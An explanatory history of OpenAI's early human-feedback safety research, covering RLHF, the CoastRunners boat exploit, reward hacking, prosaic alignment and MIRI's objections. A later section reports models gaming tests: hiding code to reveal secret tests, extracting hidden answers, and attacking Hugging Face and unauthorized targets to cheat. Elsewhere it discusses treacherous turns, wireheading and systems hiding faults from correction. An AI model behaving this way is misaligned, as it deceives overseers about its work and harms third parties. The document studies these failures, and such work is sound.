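# OpenAI's early safety research: learning from human feedback, 2016 to 2019, and what became of it

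## OpenAI's safety team in the years of games and robots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare samples of that behavior, a second network learns to predict which samples they will prefer, and the system then learns to behave in ways that network scores highly. A small safety team at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, did much of the early work on the method between 2016 and 2019, partly with the London laboratory DeepMind. In the same years the team proposed ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

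Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a few others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and at first it had no product to sell. In a July 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei, who led the safety work, put the staff at about 55. He said the lab focused on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and on learning across many environments. According to its own timeline, OpenAI did not announce a "capped-profit" company, one that limits what investors can earn, until March 2019.

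Games and robots took up most of OpenAI's research time. On June 12, 2017, Ilya Sutskever, who ran the research, sent Musk the first of a series of progress reports. The reports later became public through litigation and OpenAI's own posts, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The first covered computing power, a program that played the video game Dota 2, the rapid learning of new games, a robot hand meant to solve a Rubik's cube, and agents that improve by competing with copies of themselves. Sutskever mentioned language only as something that simulated agents might invent among themselves.

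### Reinforcement learning in one small example

In a simple example, a corridor has five squares, with a coin on the rightmost one. The agent, the system in training, starts on the middle square. At each step it receives an observation (the number of its square) and takes an action (left or right). A step left from the leftmost square leaves it where it is. The reward function is the rule that scores behavior, here giving 1 point for reaching the coin and taking off 0.1 for every move. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, here a probability of going right from each square.

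A policy that picks left or right with equal chance needs 14 moves on average, so it scores −0.4. The best policy always goes right, takes two moves and scores 0.8. The agent isn't told which direction is correct and has to learn it from the scores.

A policy gradient method runs the current policy many times, compares each result with what the policy usually earns, and makes actions with better-than-usual results more likely and actions with worse results less likely. A2C (advantage actor-critic), TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) are all policy gradient methods, and TRPO and PPO also limit how much a single update can change the policy. In the corridor, a lucky early run of two moves to the right beats the average by 1.2 points, so the update makes both moves more likely.

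The Dota program worked on the same principle on a far larger scale. Its policy was a neural network. Sutskever told Musk that each experiment on a simplified one-against-one version of the game used more than 1,000 processor cores.

### Writing as a series of actions

A language model is a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. (Strictly it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every word that could follow. To write, the computer draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

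p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018 and GPT-2 in February 2019. Between the two, in December 2018, Altman wrote to Musk that language was moving fast and that he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within the next year.

Nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning requires a game. The text so far can serve as the observation, the next word as the action, and the language model itself as the policy. The terms line up like this:

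| | Corridor | Dota 2 | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Number of the square | State of the match | The article and the summary so far |
| Action | Left or right | An order to the character | The next word |
| Reward | Coin minus cost of moves | Winning, plus gains along the way | No obvious formula |

In practice, an Atari game offers at most 18 actions at each step, while GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens. A summary also usually gets a score only after its last word. But a policy gradient method can in principle train a language model just as it trains a game player, if somebody can fill in the bottom right cell of the table.

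### Why the reward is the hard part

For a game with a score, the reward function takes one line of code that reads the number on the screen. It is harder to write one for a household robot told to "clean the table". If the programmer bases the reward on how few objects are left on the table, the robot can earn full reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor. Adding a penalty for broken plates doesn't stop the robot from throwing away the mail, or from dropping a cloth over the mess so that its camera sees a clear surface. Each fix covers only the cases the programmer thought of, and training pushes the robot toward any others that earn a high reward.

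Summaries are no easier to score. One common automatic measure counts how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. "The bank sued the company" and "The company sued the bank" share every word, so a plain word count gives the false one the same score as the true one. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It can happen even in games that have a score, as OpenAI found with a boat race in 2016.

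Amodei thought wrongly specified goals posed the same problem in weak and powerful systems. In the interview with Wiblin, he compared a simple game-playing agent or a cleaning robot with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people at most intellectual work. Any of them can do something unpredictable if its goal is wrong, and the damage grows with what the system controls. This was the argument for studying the problem in simple systems. The argument is reasonable for wrongly specified goals but weaker for dangers that appear only when a system understands more than the people checking it, and the team came to spend much of its time on those dangers.

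Researchers in 2016 already knew two ways to avoid writing a reward function by hand. One is imitation, in which researchers record a person doing the task and train the policy to copy the recorded actions. This works when people can do the task well and the recordings cover the situations the system will meet. It fails when no person can demonstrate the task, as with a simulated robot whose joints are nothing like a human's. Small errors also accumulate, because one slip puts the system in a position the demonstrator was never in, where it has nothing to copy.

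A comment in the 2018 online discussion of *AI Safety via Debate*, one of the team's papers, describes a less obvious difficulty. Copying an expert exactly is generally harder than doing the expert's task, so a limited system will copy only approximately, and an approximate copy may lose the property that mattered. The comment gives the example of a robot picking up a glass. A movement that stays within a centimeter of the expert's throughout is a close imitation by most measures, but the gripper may still miss the glass.

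The other known way, inverse reinforcement learning, was to infer the goal from the demonstrations and then train the system on that goal. In principle the system can then outdo its teacher, because it pursues the person's goal instead of copying their movements. But the method still needs a demonstration, and many reward functions fit the same behavior. (A reward of zero for everything fits any behavior.) To choose among these reward functions, the method needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. If the demonstrator drops a cup, for example, the system has to work out whether they meant to.

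The safety team built its main line of work on the fact that people can often judge what they cannot do. Someone who could never do a backflip, or steer a strange robot through one, can still watch two attempts and pick the better one.

### The people

Amodei, a physicist by training, came to OpenAI in mid-2016 after working on speech recognition at Baidu and then at Google. That summer he and Paul Christiano, with several co-authors, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists five ways learning systems can go wrong. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) gives his title that November as team lead for safety research. From 2018 he also directed research across the lab.

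Christiano joined full-time in 2017. Filan, introducing him on a later podcast, said that Christiano received a doctorate in learning theory that same year and eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

When Wiblin asked about the safety team in July 2017, Amodei said that it consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. OpenAI had about 55 people at the time. The third was very probably Geoffrey Irving, who arrived in the middle of that year. Irving had co-led a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks and had earlier worked at Pixar, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. He was convinced early on that language was the most important place to test the team's ideas, and in 2018 he began to build a larger group around language models.

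Daniel Ziegler, one of its engineers, had left a doctorate at Stanford. That November, Wiblin and Harris (2018) presented him in *PhD or programming?* as a model for programmers who wanted to work on safety without a doctorate. Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu and Tom Brown also worked on the 2019 language project. Brown had already co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences, Wu co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Stiennon became first author of the 2020 summarization paper. Irving also hired Chelsea Voss in 2019. Voss (2023) recalls in a post that she came as an engineer to work directly on alignment.

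By then safety had a formal place in the lab. A draft announcement of March 2019 in the *OpenAI Email Archives* counts around 100 employees in three areas: capabilities, safety and policy. A month later Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides, divided safety into four subteams:

- Reflection, which Irving led, worked on learning what people want by asking them questions, and aimed for answers they would still endorse after thinking it over.
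- Clarity tried to interpret what goes on inside neural networks.
- Robustness asked what can still go wrong when the training goal is right, for instance accidents during training or inputs that trigger bad behavior.
- Foresight studied how networks improve with size, partly to help judge whether and when AGI might arrive.

Most of the projects in the rest of this history came from Reflection and its forerunners. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, later told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that their purpose was to get the models to listen to people and try to do what people want.

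### How much weight the team carried

The evidence on how much OpenAI prioritized safety is mixed, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the matter. Sutskever's June 2017 report to Musk has no entry on safety, although the safety team published its first major paper that month. Musk was a donor who wanted striking results, so the omission may reflect his interests more than the lab's. In July Sutskever brought up one safety topic, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. He expected to solve the problem completely by the end of August. Irving's slides of April 2019 still list it among the open questions.

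In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders were considering raising money through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens. Altman told Musk that he had spoken to some of the safety team and heard "a lot of concerns", and that he wanted the staff's agreement before going ahead. Ten days later Musk refused to support the sale. OpenAI dropped the idea, but it is hard to tell how much the safety team's objections mattered. In the same exchange Greg Brockman, another founder, who was asking for money at the time, promised growing effort on what he called the safety and control problem and said he thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years.

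The jury in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI sided with the company, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam testified at the trial about a meeting where Musk announced that Tesla would compete with OpenAI for engineers. Achiam called Musk's hurried approach to AGI reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and a colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a joke trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The story suggests that people with standing in the lab approved of such objections, but a company witness told it years afterwards, and it is weak evidence about who won the arguments.

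Amodei told Wiblin that most colleagues were supportive but disagreed widely about how much anyone could do so early. He thought it perhaps more than 50 percent likely that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI approached, and he compared his work to installing a fire alarm.

Irving was less optimistic than Amodei, and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours he recalled sketching their disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behavior would keep behaving well as it grew, in which case collecting good human judgments might be most of what the lab needed to do. Irving expected this to fail at some point beyond human ability, where none of the training data would apply. People would then need help making those judgments, and two of the team's projects were attempts to provide it.

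### The projects in order

- **November 2016:** Christiano sets out the case for aligning AI systems built with known methods.
- **December 2016:** OpenAI publishes the boat race, in which an agent collects points without finishing.
- **June 2017:** The team and DeepMind train game players and simulated robots on human comparisons.
- **May 2018:** Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose debate between two AI agents before a human judge.
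- **October 2018:** Christiano and colleagues publish experiments on iterated amplification, which builds answers to hard questions out of easier ones.
- **September 2019:** Ziegler and colleagues fine-tune GPT-2 on human preferences.

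## A boat race won without finishing

In 2016 OpenAI was using its Universe software to train and measure agents on a large collection of games. One was CoastRunners, a motorboat race. Most players try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for moving along the course.

OpenAI's researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race, so they used the score as the reward and added the game to an internal benchmark for racing games. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result that December in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire,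 crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

### Why circling wins

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the course has 25 targets worth 100 points each, a run lasts at most two minutes, and crossing the finish line ends the run and earns no points. A boat that hits every target on the course and finishes scores 2,500. A second boat takes 20 seconds to reach the lagoon, then circles there, hitting three targets every 10 seconds. In the remaining 100 seconds it completes ten circles and scores 3,000, 20 percent more than the first boat.

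A policy gradient method will therefore favor circling. The learning algorithm did its job. The fault was in the reward.

The obvious fix is a bonus for finishing. In this example, any bonus above 500 points makes racing the better choice. But if the time limit goes up to five minutes, the boat can circle 28 times and score 8,400, so the bonus has to exceed 5,900. The agent also has to reach the finish line by chance during training before it can learn that the bonus exists, while hitting targets earns points from the first minute.

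Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a review from DeepMind, put the boat's behavior down to badly designed reward shaping. Shaping means paying an agent for steps on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. It can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme the designer gives every position s a value Φ(s) and pays the agent for the change in value when it moves to the next position s′:

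F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number no greater than 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ is 1 and Φ is the distance covered along the course in meters, the boat gains a point for every meter forward and loses one for every meter back, so a full circle adds zero points. The CoastRunners targets give points again each time they reappear, so a boat can keep gaining points by circling forever.

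### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Clark and Amodei presented the boat as a small example of a general problem. Six months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had listed it among five problems that its authors thought researchers could already study by experiment. Three of the six authors, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, gave their affiliation as Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI.

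They wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems" when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation mistakes. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects but did not cover those subjects. They also avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought were unnecessary for the argument and tended to make it speculative and imprecise.

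A fictional office-cleaning robot supplies an example of each problem:

| Problem | Where the fault lies | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective is wrong | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective is wrong | Switch off its own vision, because it earns reward when it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The objective is right but too expensive to check often | Throw out a stray phone as if it were a candy wrapper, because it can seldom ask the owner |
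| Safe exploration | The learning process | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | The learning process | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Amodei and colleagues already had a partial answer to the problem of scalable oversight. They described an agent that sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its runs and suggested training a model to predict the reward on the rest. As a first test, they proposed having an agent learn Atari games from a small number of reward signals. The team's 2017 experiments with human comparisons followed a similar plan.

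### How a system comes to game its reward

Amodei and colleagues traced reward hacking to several causes. The one closest to the boat race is Goodhart's law, an idea from economics. It holds that a measure that normally tracks success stops tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure itself. If a designer notices that a robot cleans more when it uses more bleach, and makes bleach consumption the reward, the robot can earn that reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Something similar probably happened in CoastRunners. People hit targets as they race past them, so a high score usually means a good race, but in the lagoon the boat could score highly without racing.

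Other causes involve how an agent perceives the world. The cleaning robot, for instance, can confirm that an office is clean only through its camera. If the reward depends on an abstract idea, a neural network may have to recognize it, and some inputs fool neural networks. Complexity also matters, because a larger system has more bugs and a more capable agent has more ways to exploit them.

The most worrying cause is that a computer or a person has to work out the reward in the physical world. An agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with the sensor that counts its score. Researchers call this wireheading. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. In CoastRunners, the boat earned its points within the rules of the game, without any such interference.

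Amodei and colleagues offered many partial defenses and expected none of them to be enough. A cap on the total reward removes the incentive for extreme strategies, but a cleaning robot can still reach the cap by closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. Several different reward measures are harder to game than one, unless the same trick works on all of them. Designers could also leave a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploits it, though a capable agent might recognize the trip wire and cheat elsewhere.

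### What Clark and Amodei proposed

The OpenAI post proposed three ways to correct the boat's behavior, besides designing the reward more carefully. One was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course, so an agent that copies people would try to finish it too.

Another was human feedback, in which people judge the quality of whole runs or share control with the agent. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles.

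The last was to train an agent on many similar games, so that it could infer that racing games are generally about finishing. They raised two concerns about this idea when they proposed it. An agent that had played many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might infer that leaving the road is always a minor problem. If a neural network made these inferences, it might also assign high reward to bizarre situations that match no sensible goal.

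The safety team pursued learning from human feedback, and within six months it had developed a working method with DeepMind. The method didn't end reward hacking, because an agent can also exploit a reward that a network has learned from people.

### Was it just a badly chosen score?

Amodei and colleagues argued in June 2016 that reward hacking has general causes, such as a robot's limited view of the room, which make a good objective hard for anybody to write. They were answering an objection they had raised themselves, that each case comes from its own bad objective and better designers would solve the problem. The boat race can look like simple carelessness of this kind, because OpenAI took a score that somebody else had written for human players and assumed it would work for a machine.

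The objection is right about CoastRunners, where a reward for progress along the track would have removed the incentive to circle. It is less convincing for rewards that researchers wrote for a particular task. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm wasn't touching the block. Stacking the block would have raised that face by one block's height, but the arm raised it by flipping the block upside down. A better reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, but researchers can easily miss these conditions until an agent exploits their absence.

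By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases. The list doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the rewards that worked. More importantly, they argued that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a poorer algorithm would never discover. If so, a reward that has worked for years can fail when a stronger system trains on it, even if the reward hasn't changed.

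### Reward hacking in current models

Programming has since become the main place to look for reward hacking. Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on coding problems, usually with automatic tests as the reward. A program can pass the tests without solving the problem if the model has found out what they check. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports that developers have begun to run into reward hacking as they rely more on this training.

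The measurements below come from evaluations of finished models, whereas the boat exploited the same score it was training on. A finished model that cheats on an outsider's test is carrying a habit of cheating, or at least a willingness to cheat, into a new setting. Some researchers have since tested directly whether training teaches models to please their grader.

In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task the model's intermediate submissions contained code it had hidden there to reveal the secret tests. In another the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

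METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and above 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of what the model can do, so reward hacking had made the measurement unreliable as well as damaging the work.

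*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes a June 2026 study by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Cursor had an auditor model read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. The auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from looking up a known fix instead of working one out. Looking up a fix is milder than tampering with a test, and a working programmer might see nothing wrong with it, but it defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to measure problem-solving.

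More serious behavior followed in July, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. OpenAI then built an evaluation out of extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a second copy of each answer in nearby systems that the model was not allowed to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its next model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time.

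OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke cheating, so the 48 percent figure doesn't show how often cheating happens in everyday use. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the zero, from a test with two planted systems, gives limited evidence about other tasks. The card also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra still sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated security exercises.

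Careful design of prompts and tasks seems to reduce cheating. In *TasteVal* (2026), a set of eight AI research tasks, an automated auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Astra or from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The researchers partly credited their prompts and tasks, which they had written to leave little room for cheating. Instructions can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Vaid tested six leading models and told the agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before the agents had seen any teammate's work, 33 percent cheated.

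These results support the carelessness objection more than the boat race alone would suggest, since better tasks and better training can both greatly reduce the rate of reward hacking. It is less clear whether more capable models hack their rewards more often. Rogero found conflicting results across studies, although the hacking methods have become more sophisticated.

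## Prosaic alignment and the bet on language models

In a blog post on November 19, 2016, a month before OpenAI published the boat race, Christiano argued that the same kind of failure could become dangerous in far more capable systems. He considered what would happen if developers could build AGI by enlarging and refining the learning systems they already had. He called this "prosaic AGI", meaning a system that can replicate human behavior but is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is the work of getting such a system to do what people want.

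### The argument

Christiano's case rests on three premises:

1. Developers may well build prosaic AGI. He put the chance above 10 percent.
2. They would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, because he thought other known methods would need new ideas to get past human performance.
3. Nobody knew how to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes. It could only optimize a concrete reward that a computer can easily calculate.

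To support the first premise, he pointed to the previous 30 years, in which learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of how to think. On the third, he acknowledged that researchers had many ideas for alignment, but that nobody could yet write the code for any of them. By contrast, he thought someone could already write a program that might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment.

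His example was a decentralized autonomous organization, a company run by software, without human managers, and trained to maximize profit as the boat was trained to maximize its score. It might beat human companies at making and selling cheap goods, but also at influencing government policy, extortion and manipulation, since these can raise profits too. While it is weak, the law can restrain it, and its shareholders can benefit as long as they control its computers and its reward signal. But if it becomes more powerful than its owners and the police, they have no ready way to make it serve anyone's interests.

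People could respond by agreeing to tightly restrict powerful systems. Christiano thought this would probably work but carried a significant risk, because anyone who ignored the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors with very capable systems might quickly overtake everyone else.

He still held a version of this worry in 2021, when he told Filan to imagine ten bad employees for every human being. He expected that by default people would understand less and less of what was going on, rather than face a sudden revolt. They would be like a rich man whose instructions to his staff somehow never lead to anything.

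### Why start before AGI exists

Christiano gave three reasons to begin at once: the problem was already tractable, it was important, and nobody had shown that it was infeasible.

On tractability, he argued that the alignment ideas of 2016 depended little on details that were still unknown, such as the exact design of the network. Even if they depended on those details completely, researchers would lose only a limited amount by starting early. A team could work on the most likely design, and if that design has probability p, knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p. With four equally likely designs, the limit is four.

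He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AGI came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. Even if early arrival has only a 20 percent chance, it then accounts for about 70 percent of the work's expected value (0.2 × 10 = 2 units, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival). Early AGI is also more likely to be prosaic, since there is less time for new discoveries. Even if AGI took another form, he expected it to use many of the same techniques and have some of the same problems.

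Alignment might also turn out to be easy. Christiano's answer was that researchers should then be able to solve it quickly and move on.

### MIRI's objection

Christiano's claim about feasibility was the most contested. He wrote that some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. In their view, people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply, and would be in serious trouble if they built AGI without that understanding.

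Two chess programs show the appeal of this view. One uses minimax search, which looks ahead through the possible moves and assumes the opponent always chooses the best reply. Its programmers can explain why it makes any given move. The other is a neural network trained to win. It may play better, but its programmers can't easily say what it will aim for in a position unlike any it trained on. MIRI's researchers hoped to understand intelligence in general as clearly as programmers understand minimax.

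MIRI had not dismissed machine learning, however. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which set out eight research topics for prosaic AI systems. The two main obstacles they saw were finding the right objective and preventing serious harm when the objective is slightly wrong. A system looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease, for example, might propose renting computers to search through possible remedies, but it might also propose filling the world with robotic laboratories that work quickly but severely damage the biosphere.

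One of the eight topics was getting a system to detect when its training data leaves a question open. Taylor and colleagues retold a parable about a network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers then found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under clouds. The network had learned to measure brightness. A safer system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification.

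Their standard was much higher than usual in machine learning. They wanted guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and they rejected any method that works only because the system fails to discover some fact or strategy. One reason was that a smarter learner is better at finding loopholes in its training. The other was that once a system understands that its programmers would correct a faulty objective, it has an incentive to hide the fault, because a corrected system would no longer pursue its current objective. If so, people can't count on finding mistakes by trial and error, as OpenAI did with the boat.

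Taylor and colleagues also valued *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and conversations with Christiano had inspired some of their own topics. The two sides agreed about much of the danger but disagreed mainly about whether known methods could be made safe.

Christiano replied that nobody should be confident that a problem can't be solved, because that claim covers every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of. He compared it to claiming that nobody can ever break into a particular computer system. He thought the arguments for infeasibility were nowhere near rigorous enough. He also expected that even a failed attempt would show more clearly what made the problem hard.

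He also replied that showing prosaic alignment to be infeasible would be extremely important. In that case, researchers could not catch up on alignment after building AGI, and avoiding a catastrophe would depend on coordination between developers. Strong evidence of infeasibility might persuade AI researchers to change course.

The first reply is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't make a solution likely. The second is stronger, because it justifies the research even if MIRI was right. MIRI's leaders later acted on a similar conclusion without waiting for a proof. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's account, reports that they came to put the chance of catastrophe at around 99 percent and set out to stop AGI research altogether. It puts Christiano's estimate much lower. The two sides never fully identified why they differed, and AI Impacts'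 *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of the disagreements as messy and imprecise.

### How the premises have held up

The premise that AGI might be prosaic has held up best, and the estimate of "above 10 percent" now looks cautious. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks, built with methods that researchers knew in 2016 or developed soon afterward. The most important later invention was probably the transformer, a network design from 2017, which was more an advance in engineering than a new theory of intelligence.

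Christiano was only partly right about reinforcement learning. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text that people wrote, and developers apply reinforcement learning afterward, so the model has already learned a great deal about what people mean by "clean the table" before it receives any reward. The profit-maximizing company in his example starts without this knowledge. But he expected reinforcement learning to matter most for going beyond human performance, and developers now use it that way for programming and mathematics.

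Christiano's claim that nobody could make reinforcement learning follow human wishes was fair in 2016. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later questioned the wording, because reward changes a system during training but doesn't necessarily become the system's goal. Christiano agreed, but his argument required only a policy that scores highly, and he still thought nobody knew how to choose rewards that would make a system carry out human wishes. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, so the claim is no longer true as stated. But models still hack their rewards, and people can reward only what they can judge.

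MIRI's objection is harder to assess. After GPT-4 came out, some people argued that MIRI should now consider value alignment easier, since the model followed directions and kept within moral limits fairly well. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay on that dispute, warns against assuming that MIRI expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values. Its researchers worried more about what a system would do with that understanding. Nate Soares of MIRI expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly carry over to many new areas but its good behavior doesn't. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* adds that some parts of the design will have to rest on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt.

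Irving gave 80,000 Hours a small example of a model's good behavior failing to carry over to a new task. Around 2022, his group at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did this fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely, but it would write racist poems. Irving accepted that more capable models may generalize better, but he thought developers were relying on this too much. In his view, their current mixture of methods could work, but nobody had a strong argument that it would work for systems beyond human level.

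So far, events support Christiano's decision to work on prosaic systems more clearly than they support his hope that such systems can be aligned. Even that decision could look worse if AI changes direction again. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that the next kind of AI will learn from reward functions written in code, and that the old problem of specifying them will return.

### Training on people's judgments

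Christiano had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible strategy was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. Developers would then train the model to produce highly rated actions. Nobody would have to write down a formula for human values or a mathematical definition of "low impact".

He expected simple versions to run into trouble. People often can't tell what an action will lead to. A system might also behave well under evaluation and then turn on people too quickly for anyone to respond, which researchers call a treacherous turn. But he didn't know whether these problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society, and many of the proposed fixes also relied on learning from people's evaluations.

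Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, had a more ordinary objection, that collecting human judgments would take too much time. If an agent takes 50 million steps to learn a video game and a person spends one second judging each step, the judging takes nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Researchers who expected the basic method to fail for this reason had little interest in how it might fail later on. The team's 2017 experiments answered much of the objection by having people judge only a tiny part of the agent's behavior.

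### Why language

Those experiments used games and simulated robots, where a person can judge a short video clip at a glance. Christiano, Irving and Amodei also had ideas for supervising AI on much harder questions, but these existed only as thought experiments and small mathematical models. Irving told Filan (2022) in *16*, an episode of Filan's podcast, that the team had to test these proposals in language because they involved people and machines talking problems through.

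Language also seemed necessary for specifying a machine's goals. A person can show which of two backflips they prefer by choosing between videos, but it is much harder to show this way that a doctor should be honest but tactful with a patient, or which exceptions matter. In his 2019 slides, Irving noted that researchers had no satisfactory formal definitions of "moral" or "honest". Information also has to flow from the machine to the person. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argued that natural language matters especially when an agent must report back to a person to help that person supervise it better.

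Irving also had a practical argument. He believed that aligning a strong system would require language whatever the system's task was, so a research project would always involve both language and the domain of the task. If that domain is also language, researchers have one less thing to work on.

Games might also hide the problems that come from people. People's moral views have little effect on how they judge a backflip, for example. Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that some human biases and errors may appear only in realistic settings, such as a discussion of a question about values.

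The team later chose summarization as one of its main tasks because it seemed that a judge could check a summary against the article alone. Irving told Filan that this turned out to be wrong. A good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and the summaries in one dataset converted currencies at rates their writers had looked up elsewhere.

### From a failed prototype to a team

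Christiano first tried human feedback on language in mid-2017, with help from Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who later led the work on the first GPT model. Radford had shown that year that a network trained only to predict text could learn to tell positive from negative writing with very few labeled examples. Their prototype used an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads text one word at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed quantity of numbers, whereas a transformer, the design behind the GPT models, can look back at each earlier word directly.

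The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. The main obstacle was probably the model. If a model hardly ever writes a coherent paragraph, people have nothing good to choose from. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and in a conversation among its founders that the company later published, he said that the early models weren't smart enough for RLHF and that this was the whole reason for scaling them up. Another founder added that the safety team had also worked on scaling to forecast AI progress, and Amodei agreed.

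Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate. Christiano recalls being less convinced than Irving that language was the most important domain. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which set out to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Amodei wanted a stronger model than the first GPT, one that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He and other safety researchers worked with Radford on its successor, GPT-2.

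In 2017 Christiano planned to finish a language version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and to have a first prototype of iterated amplification running on language models around the end of that year. He later judged both schedules about 2.5 times too optimistic. The team had to build much of the software for training large language models while GPT-2 was still in development, and it published its first results in September 2019.

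## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2017

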